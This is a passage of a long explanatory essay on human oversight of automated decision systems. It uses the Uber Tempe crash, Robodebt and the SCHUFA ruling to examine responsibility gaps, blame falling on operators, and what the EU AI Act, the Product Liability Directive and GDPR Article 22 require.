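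The same person needs to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits very well but feel no responsibility for its use because they expect commanders to take it. The commanders know that they are responsible, but they overrate the weapon because nobody has trained them properly. Everyone has behaved more or less reasonably, yet there is a responsibility gap. The same could happen in recruitment. The provider's engineers may know that the tool is unreliable on career gaps but assume that a recruiter will deal with it, while the recruiter accepts responsibility for the decisions but assumes that the tool is reliable.

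People and firms can have control in this sense and still act badly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions and is guilty because of it. A firm that chose a tool because it screens out carers would likewise be in full control of its discrimination.

The account is better at diagnosis than at setting a standard. It requires responsiveness to be "sufficient" for the purpose, but leaves society to decide how much that is and whose reasons count. A firm could also claim after an afternoon's training that its recruiter was "in a position to understand" the tool. The account addresses this by requiring tracing to identify people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just someone to blame afterwards. It also recommends studying whether real operators can do what their job descriptions assume, which is the right thing to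 ask for, though few firms would want to pay for such a study.

### Blame for the nearest person

A company can seem to close a responsibility gap just by naming someone as the overseer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with the press coverage, and describes how responsibility can fall on a human operator who had limited control over what the system did, while the technology and the people who made it escape blame.

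Crootof and colleagues describe the August 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and another ship, in which ten sailors died. The destroyer had a new navigation system that had proved prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this switched off several safeguards and allowed sailors to transfer the steering from one station to another without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and he eventually pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers, although it later decided to replace the touchscreen controls with physical ones.

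In the best-known case involving AI, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. Uber's software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The operator had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a 2019 report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

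The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it did not allow for a pedestrian away from a crossing. Smart Cities Dive reported that it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, and identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically, so the car began to slow gradually. According to the newsletter article *Blind Spot*, the software alerted the operator one second after it identified the emergency. That left her about 0.2 seconds, less time than anyone needs to react.

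The operator's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm, so she seems less of a scapegoat than those facts alone suggest. She was looking at her phone, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

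Uber contributed considerably to the crash. Fortune reports that Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier, while General Motors' Cruise used two. The testing unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told the investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber meant this to reassure them, but it also suggests that much of the failure lay in the old software.

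Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of her death, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The following year a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

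The Tempe case is only partly a moral crumple zone, because the operator had more control than Elish's definition suggests and neglected a duty she could have performed. But managers at Uber had decided to rely on one person, alone at night on a route she had driven many times, to make up for software that couldn't brake in an emergency. Of the people whose decisions contributed to the death, only she has been convicted of a crime for it. Crootof and colleagues note that American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots, rather than the people who designed or bought the machine. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns, on technical grounds, against such "scapegoating", since failures often come from design decisions that the human cannot affect.

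### Robodebt and the missing check

The Australian government, by contrast, removed the staff member who did the checking. Its Robodebt scheme, announced in 2015 and abandoned in 2019–2020, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Officials had long compared the earnings people reported to the welfare agency with those their employers reported to the tax office. When the figures differed, a staff member investigated and might ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the system instead sent the recipient a letter telling them to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or could no longer find their payslips, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from that.

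The method calculated debts that people did not owe. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight. A woman who earned 26,000 Australian dollars between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits until June, had no income while she was claiming. Averaging assigned her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year, so she appeared to have hidden her earnings, and the agency billed her.

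In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. By then it had claimed more than 1.7 billion dollars from over 400,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt's software did simple arithmetic that nobody would call AI, but the case shows how many purposes one routine human check had served. Staff corrected errors by asking for payslips, and people could phone them to explain their side. Staff also worked slowly, which limited the damage. The agency had been investigating about 20,000 cases a year by hand, while Robodebt at its height sent out roughly that many letters in a week. When the government removed staff from the process to save money, it lost all three safeguards, and it seems not to have considered them separately.

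Still, involving a person would not necessarily have saved the scheme, because staff ordered to apply averaging would have produced the same unlawful debts more slowly. In a roughly comparable case, the US state of Michigan used a system called MIDAS that accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of review, but nearly half of the reviewed accusations were still false. Michigan settled a class action by promising to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

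Robodebt also had no operator who could take the blame, whereas in Tempe investigators knew within hours whose job it had been to watch the road. Ministers, senior officials and lawyers had each made or approved part of Robodebt. It took eight years from the announcement, and a court case, a class action and a royal commission, to establish who had known what.

### Who pays in the EU?

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to address this. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission dropped the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) dates its withdrawal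 from the Commission's work programme to 11 February 2025 and notes that it has no successor.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that the proposal left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to say a system had a "human in the loop" without giving further details. A firm could have reduced its exposure by adding a recruiter who approved everything.

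The new Product Liability Directive is the main instrument that remains at EU level. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, and lawyers disputed whether that directive covered software as a product. Under the new directive, software, including AI, is a product.

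Suppose a hospital uses software to look for bleeding in brain scans. The software misses a bleed, the doctor accepts the result, and the patient suffers brain damage. The patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, but she has to show that the software was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

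The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the doctor should have noticed. If a defect and another person's mistake together caused the harm, the manufacturer is liable to the patient for all of it, though it may then try to recover a share from the hospital. Contract terms that limit this liability have no effect against the injured person. In this respect the directive remedies the moral crumple zone, at least where money is concerned. The 1985 directive had the same two rules, but they were of little use for software that might not count as a product. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an American law review article, argues for a similar shift of liability from the humans in the loop to those who build the system.

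The directive does much less for the rejected applicant. It covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but discrimination or purely financial loss is not enough by itself for a claim. If the ranking tool put her at the bottom because she had cared for a parent, she must rely on anti-discrimination or data protection law, usually in a claim against the employer. The new liability rules therefore leave out the harms for which people most often demand oversight of hiring tools. The recruiter can still lose her job over a failed check, but she is unlikely to be sued, because employers generally answer for what their staff do at work.

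Companies that buy AI services from each other can add protection by contract. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a client can see that a provider has assigned and trained somebody as human backup, but not whether the backup is real. A promise to pay if the backup fails would be better evidence, since a provider with a sham backup could not afford to make it. To cover the client's expected loss, the promised sum must be at least the loss divided by the probability of proving the failure. If the client stands to lose €100,000 and could prove the failure only half the time, the sum must be at least €200,000. Courts in some countries would reduce it to the actual loss. English courts may enforce more if the clause protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has yet recognised human backup as one. The proposal is still theoretical, and Bauer calibrated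 its figures rather than estimating them from data.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues modelled their title on "greenwashing", in which a company advertises its one recycled product and doesn't mention the others. A company humanwashes when it mentions a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe, without saying what that person sees, when they can step in, or whether the oversight makes any difference. They quote Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who wrote in 2022 that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm.

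They think the metaphor of a person in the loop causes some of the harm, because it suggests that somebody is steering even where no loop exists. Early engineers used it to describe a real circuit, in which sensors on a remote-controlled machine sent information to a controller and the controller sent instructions back. A person could join that circuit. A hiring decision has no such circuit, because after the rejection goes out, nothing comes back from the applicant to show the recruiter whether it was right.

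They advise asking what effect the person is supposed to have and what evidence there is that she has it. If a firm can't answer, they would treat the claim as humanwashing. This is good advice, and close to what Crootof and colleagues ask of legislators. But the paper is a short polemic and does not measure how common humanwashing is, though it mentions plans to survey and observe people who do this work. Regulators have also started to consider whether the person has any real effect. According to Bauer, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems make clear that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if she cannot overturn its output.

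One reply to the charge is that even a weak overseer gives victims someone to question. A named person can receive a complaint, give evidence in court, and tell an investigator what her managers told her to do. The people who received Robodebt letters would have been glad to have such a person to contact. Crootof and colleagues mention a Connecticut law requiring companies that remotely disable a customer's product to publish the name and phone number of a person who handles complaints. Being able to call that person has some value, even though nobody expects them to have prevented the problem.

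The reply is a good reason to have a named contact but a poor reason to call her an overseer. She can answer questions about a decision without having approved it, but she needs the file, someone in the firm who knows how the tool works, and the authority to reopen the case. Without these, she is like the clerk Crootof and colleagues describe at a vehicle licensing office, who can only tell people that the computer won't let her do anything else. If the firm presents her as the safeguard, she may also take the blame for a decision she could neither explain nor change.

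## What does the EU AI Act require of those who build and use high-risk systems?

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider's main duty, set out in Article 14, is to build a system that a person can oversee. Article 13 also requires the provider to explain the system in written instructions. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign a suitable person to oversee the system and enable them to do the job. As of December 2026, the three articles are not yet binding, but companies are already designing products and signing contracts with them in mind.

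### What the provider must build

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A second program that checks the first is therefore not enough. The duty also covers the interface. If a ranking tool emailed a recruiter a finished list and gave her no way to open an application or change its place, the tool would not meet the requirement, however accurate it was. But the paragraph doesn't require a person to approve every output. A recruiter who watches batches of letters and can stop them may also be overseeing the tool.

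The second paragraph sets the aim of reducing risks, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. One of these, Article 9, requires the provider to first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as that is technically feasible. If the engineers know that their tool marks down career gaps and they can fix it, they must do so rather than leave the recruiter to spot the affected applicants. The aim also covers misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a provider may sell its scores as a guide to which applications to read first, but it can easily foresee that a busy firm will reject everyone who scores below 60 points without reading their applications.

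Article 14(3) requires providers to match oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A tool that puts applications in reading order needs less oversight than one that sends out rejections. Providers can build a measure into the system, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the ranking tool could hold all rejections overnight, or the instructions could tell the firm to have a second recruiter reread 50 rejected applications a week. The delay works in every firm that buys the tool, but the rereading happens only if the firm pays for the recruiter's time. Article 14 sets no preference between the two kinds of measure.

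The fourth paragraph lists five things that the provider must enable the overseer to do.

| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | She knows that the tool reads scanned certificates badly, and she can see when scores suddenly fall |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept a score just because the tool produced it |
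| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 62 is a percentage of the required skills or a comparison with other applicants |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can read some applications without scores, move an applicant up the list or withdraw a rejection |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can stop the letters halfway through a batch without losing the remaining applications |

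The provider must do all this "as appropriate and proportionate", and people can disagree about what that requires. Stopping safely is also harder to define for a hiring tool than for an industrial robot. If the recruiter stops the tool after it has sent 400 of 950 rejection letters, no more go out, but 400 people already believe they have been turned down. A useful stop function would also give her a list of those people.

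### Two people for a face match

The fifth paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing, for instance, their faces with a database. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover the ranking tool, or software that only checks whether the applicant in a video interview is the person shown in her passport.

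The two people will catch more false matches if they work separately. If each of them misses a false match three times in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it about nine times in a hundred. If the second person just copies the first, both will miss it thirty times in a hundred. Real checkers will probably fall somewhere in between, because they are looking at the same blurred picture.

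The requirement for two checks does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself without such a law. Legislators may have had in mind a border post with one officer on duty at night. But the exception can also remove the second check in cases where a wrong match could lead to arrest or deportation.

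### What the provider must disclose

The recruiter's employer did not build the tool and can't inspect how it works, so the employer depends on the provider's instructions for use. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires these instructions to state the tool's purpose, the accuracy the provider found in testing, and any known circumstances that could lower that accuracy or put fundamental rights at risk. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures, the maintenance the tool needs and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs.

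The instructions must also include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups. This should almost always be appropriate for a hiring tool, because a high average accuracy can hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants have been caring for relatives, and the tool misjudges 24 of them and 76 of the other 950. The provider can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, even though the tool misjudged almost half the carers. If the recruiter saw only the average, she would have no reason to look at the carers more closely.

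Many new recruitment tools run on a large language model that the provider rents from another company. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the software and compliance teams of an Italian bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist for such tools. They found that the provider remains responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the company that made the model. The employer then lacks that information too, and may struggle to oversee the tool meaningfully. They have not yet tested the checklist empirically.

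They also describe how such a tool usually works. It extracts facts from each CV, converts them into numbers, scores them against the job description and draws up a shortlist for a recruiter to decide on. If the software misreads a date at the first stage, the recruiter will see a low score correctly calculated from the wrong date, and she will find the mistake only by opening the CV.

Since deployers must follow the provider's instructions, a provider has some reason to write demanding ones. It could tell an employer to "review every output carefully", even though employers buy ranking tools to avoid reading all 1,000 applications, and then blame the employer when something goes wrong. Article 14 requires measures left to the deployer to be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". A provider that prescribes a review no customer could realistically carry out has arguably not met its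 own duty, but the employer would have to make that argument after the harm was done.

### What the employer must do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For example, if a company uses a system to rank job applicants, a competent recruiter knows enough about the job to recognise a good applicant whom the system scored badly. She has also been trained to understand the system's weaknesses, and has the authority to invite the applicant ranked 800th to an interview without asking her manager.

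The support she needs most is time. Reviewing 1,000 applications at two minutes each took her about 33 hours. If her manager allows one eight-hour day, she has less than 29 seconds for each. An inspector could reasonably call that a lack of support, but Article 26 sets no minimum review time and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the clause that allows national laws and collective agreements to give workers more protection when employers use AI. A union might therefore be able to negotiate a minimum review time for recruiters.

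The employer must also see that the data it controls, such as the answers on its application form, is relevant and sufficiently representative.

Deployers must monitor the system in line with the instructions. If they have reason to think that it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Suppose the recruiter notices in the second week that nobody with a career gap has scored above 40. Her employer must stop using the tool and report the problem, rather than correct those scores by hand and carry on. Deployers must also report any "serious incident" immediately, first to the provider. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could qualify.

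The duty to suspend is weak because it applies only when the employer has reason to suspect a problem. A firm that never compares applicants with and without career gaps may never have such a reason, and so never have to suspend anything. The duty to monitor is meant to prevent this, but it follows the provider's instructions. If those don't cover career gaps, the firm can claim that it monitored everything it was told to. Evidence may also be lost, because deployers have to keep the automatic logs under their control only for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An applicant who learns about the problem after eight months may find that the logs have been deleted.

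Article 4 of the Act covers AI literacy separately. In its 2024 wording, it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, whether or not the system is high-risk. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the AI literacy requirements have been enforceable since February 2025. The Commission proposed in 2025 to shift this task to itself and national governments, so employers should check older advice on Article 4 against the amended text. Whatever that text requires, the recruiter's employer must train her as an overseer under Article 26.

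Under Article 99, a company that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Transparency and Information to Deployers*, from the compliance site myctrl.tools, gives the same figures for Article 13. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

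### Can a company avoid the rules by adding a person?

These requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so providers have a reason to argue that theirs are not high-risk. According to Bauer, the draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026 reject one such argument, that the tool only advises and a person decides, where that person cannot overturn the output.

The Act's text also suggests that a hiring tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. It classes recruitment systems as high-risk if they are meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", and a tool can do both before any person decides. Article 14 also mentions high-risk systems that provide recommendations for human decisions. The Act exempts listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as software that only converts applications to a common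 format. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a tool that scores applicants from their personal histories almost certainly profiles them.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends, judged from its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Suppose a manager pastes 1,000 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best 50. The draft would treat the chatbot as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for any office task and does not consistently exclude hiring. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed people using the chatbot to sort applicants. If the provider has consistently excluded hiring, the manager's firm may have changed the system's purpose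 and become the provider of a high-risk system. The firm would then have to meet Article 14 for software it didn't write and cannot modify, which in practice probably means it must stop using the chatbot to sort applicants.

The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission does not seem to have finalised the May draft. It has also promised guidelines on the requirements themselves, where it could explain what it expects of an overseer, but it does not appear to have issued them yet.

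### The Act sets no pass mark

The Act requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it "effectively", but no article specifies how many errors they must catch, or how quickly. If a tester planted 100 wrong scores and the recruiter caught 60, the Act would give no way to tell whether the firm had passed. Article 13 requires the provider to state how accurate the tool is, but does not require a figure for the tool and the recruiter together, even though their joint result is what affects applicants.

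A single detection rate set in statute may not suit every system. Catching 60% of wrong scores might be tolerable where rejected applicants can ask for a second look, but terrible where a system doses medicine. A provider could also reach any fixed rate by planting obvious errors. A better rule would require each provider to state what rate it expects, for which kinds of error, and how it measured that rate. Authorities could then question the figure and compare it with what happens in use. As the Act stands, most providers of hiring tools will judge for themselves whether their oversight is effective, because they can carry out their own conformity assessment, the formal check before a system goes on sale.

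The provision on automation bias is weaker still. It requires the provider to enable the overseer to "remain aware" of her tendency to rely too much on the tool. A banner reading "This score may be wrong" might meet this requirement. But someone can know about a bias and still have it, and the recruiter will probably stop noticing the banner by the twentieth application.

The drafters had some excuse for not requiring providers to prevent automation bias, since much of it comes from deadlines, workload and managers who dislike delays, which providers do not control. A duty to prevent it would make providers answerable for how their customers run their offices. The law could still require more of providers in the areas they do control, such as whether a recruiter sees the score before or after she reads the application. No court has yet had occasion to rule on this, but one could reach that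 result by reading the awareness provision together with the first paragraph, on the ground that oversight by someone who always agrees is not effective.

### The unfinished European standard

The EU usually leaves such details to technical standards. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law unless an authority proves otherwise.

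In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only a standard on quality management had appeared by then and that the one on human oversight was still being developed.

However, a draft exists. DIN, the German standards institute, lists it as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment on it in Germany until 7 October 2026. It is meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so employers like the recruiter's are not its main readers. The contents list has headings on how much time a person has to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. These are the right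 subjects, but it is unclear whether the final standard will set a pass mark for the bias test.

DIN's list also groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. For the recruiter, these might mean reading a weekly report, looking at an application when the tool flags it, and watching the letters go out. No group covers approving every output, though remote biometric identification has its own section on human review. The drafters seem to expect that most overseers will watch and correct a system, and that few will have to approve each output.

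The final text could come quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the consultation on a draft goes well, CEN and CENELEC will skip the usual formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time that providers badly need, but a serious gap that someone pointed out in the oversight draft this autumn may remain until the second edition.

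### Spain's practical advice

Until the standard is available, companies can look to national supervisors for guidance. Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to Article 14 that it developed with companies in a pilot scheme. The guide is not binding and predates the 2026 amendments, but it is much more concrete than the Act.

Its most useful suggestion is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to test and train its overseers. In AESIA's example, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor must notice, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. For the ranking tool, the provider could supply 100 invented applications, ten of them with absurd scores, and the employer would see how many the recruiter finds. AESIA would allow this mode only in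 test environments, because a planted error in live use could harm someone. The drawback is that people who know they are being tested tend to pay more attention than they do in their normal work.

The agency also wants systems to record what the software proposed and what the person decided. An inspector could then see, for example, that the recruiter changed none of 1,000 scores. That would be a good reason to test her, though it wouldn't prove she was careless.

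AESIA gives more doubtful advice on how closely people should be involved. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends a human in the loop who validates each action, even when there are very many. It discourages a human on the loop, which it defines as someone who corrects actions afterwards, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. That concern is reasonable, and the recommendation makes sense for a public official who decides on family benefits one case at a time. But the Act does not require anyone to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, and AESIA itself accepts that high volumes often make this impossible. If an employer followed the advice but gave its recruiter one day for 1,000 applications, the recruiter would formally validate each action but provide very little oversight.

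AESIA refers readers to part 1 of the European standard for more on oversight, but this reference is out of date. Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers only logging, and oversight has moved to part 3.

### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation amending the Act, has been in force since 27 July. It postponed the high-risk rules because standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the oversight standard is late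 again, providers will have to show in some other way that people can oversee their systems effectively.

If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. An employer that buys the ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without an overseer who meets the standards of Article 26, provided the design doesn't change significantly. According to Legal 500, the preamble says this test applies to each type and model, which seems to mean that a firm buying the same unchanged model in 2029 could benefit too. Systems intended for public authorities, such as public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, but private employers have no such deadline. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still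 apply to them. However, the provider has an incentive to sell the tool before December 2027 and then leave its design alone, even where a redesign would make it easier to oversee.

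## When must a person take part in a decision about an individual?

An employer that buys its ranking tool before December 2027 may avoid the AI Act's oversight rules, but Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits how the employer can use the scores. Article 22, which has applied since May 2018, concerns whether somebody took part in a particular decision about a person, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether somebody can step in while a system runs.

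Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic site on constitutional law, divides the GDPR's rule into three conditions. An organisation must have made a decision about an individual, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the individual or affect them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a welfare benefit has a legal effect. For similarly significant effects, the GDPR's preamble gives the examples of refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention.

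If the recruiter approves 50 invitations and lets the tool reject the other 950 applicants, the firm has taken 950 solely automated decisions, because Article 22 protects each applicant separately.

The firm may do this only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Consent is doubtful in hiring, because an applicant who fears rejection if she refuses is hardly free to say no. The contract exception is more promising. In guidelines endorsed in 2018, European data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A firm with 1,000 applications would find it harder to argue that it needs software, since a recruiter can read them all in a week.

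If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health.

In the same guidelines, the authorities said that a decision still counts as "solely" automated if the person involved lacks the authority or competence to change it. Otherwise, the firm could escape Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve" 1,000 times. Guidelines do not bind judges, but in 2023 two courts ruled out much of this workaround.

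### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a person whom the court papers call OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Yet the lender probably couldn't explain to OQ a score that SCHUFA had calculated.

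A German court referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). They also saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 if the scoring counted only as preparation for someone else's decision.

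*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which the individual does not have to invoke. Because the article is worded as a right of the individual, a company could otherwise have argued that it had done nothing wrong until somebody objected. Under the judges' reading, an employer that automatically rejects 950 people without a valid exception is breaking the law even if none of them complains.

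How much reliance on a score counts as drawing strongly on it is less clear. A high refusal rate alone does not prove strong reliance, since careful staff may also agree with a score that is usually right. The bank needs other evidence, such as what its staff considered besides the score and when they decided against it.

The ruling also doesn't apply to every hiring tool. An outside company that scores applicants and sells the results to employers may be making decisions itself, as SCHUFA was. But when an employer runs the tool in-house, the employer makes the decision, and the question is whether its recruiter contributed anything to it.

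### Uber's fraud team

An appeal court in Amsterdam considered this question in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers, supported by a union and a campaign group, argued that their dismissals were automated. Uber replied that specialists in Kraków investigated the software's alerts and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted Uber's argument in 2021.

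The appeal judges found that Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. It had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the specialists had, and nobody had heard the drivers in person before closing their accounts. Drivers who lost their accounts also lost the income from them, so the effect was significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Later that year a court ordered Uber to pay about €584,000 for not handing over information that the appeal judges had told it to disclose.

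A company that says people decided must therefore be able to prove it. This is fair, because the driver cannot know what happened in Kraków. But the judges drew their conclusion from missing evidence, without watching the specialists work. Another company might run an equally hasty process, keep better records, and win. The ruling also doesn't bind courts outside the Netherlands.

EU legislators have since gone further for people who work through platforms such as Uber. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker can then ask for a review and must receive a written reply within two weeks. Drivers in a similar dispute would no longer need to prove that the decision was based solely on automated processing, though a court may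 still have to judge whether the person who closed the account actually made the decision.

### Will the EU relax Article 22?

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, in a separate part of the package that included the AI Act amendments. The draft would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also have allowed the contract exception to apply even where a person could have made the decision.

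EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the draft moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Its policy officer, Domínguez de Olazábal, warned in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that automation could become lawful "simply because the business model depends on it". This criticism has some force. At present, a rejected applicant can argue that automation was unnecessary because a recruiter could have read 1,000 applications. Under the Commission's wording, that argument would fail, and an employer could justify automation partly by having too few recruiters.

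The governments of the member states accepted half of the proposal. The presidency of the Council, where those governments negotiate, proposed keeping the prohibition and its status as a right in an explanatory note of April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026). It also proposed stating in the preamble that the contract exception can apply even when automation is not the only way to take the decision. A draft from May (Council of the EU, 2026) adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive. The employer would therefore compare automated tools with each other but would not have to compare them with a recruiter.

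The Council agreed its negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. The 2018 version of Article 22 remains the law until those talks conclude.

### The UK allows what the EU prohibits

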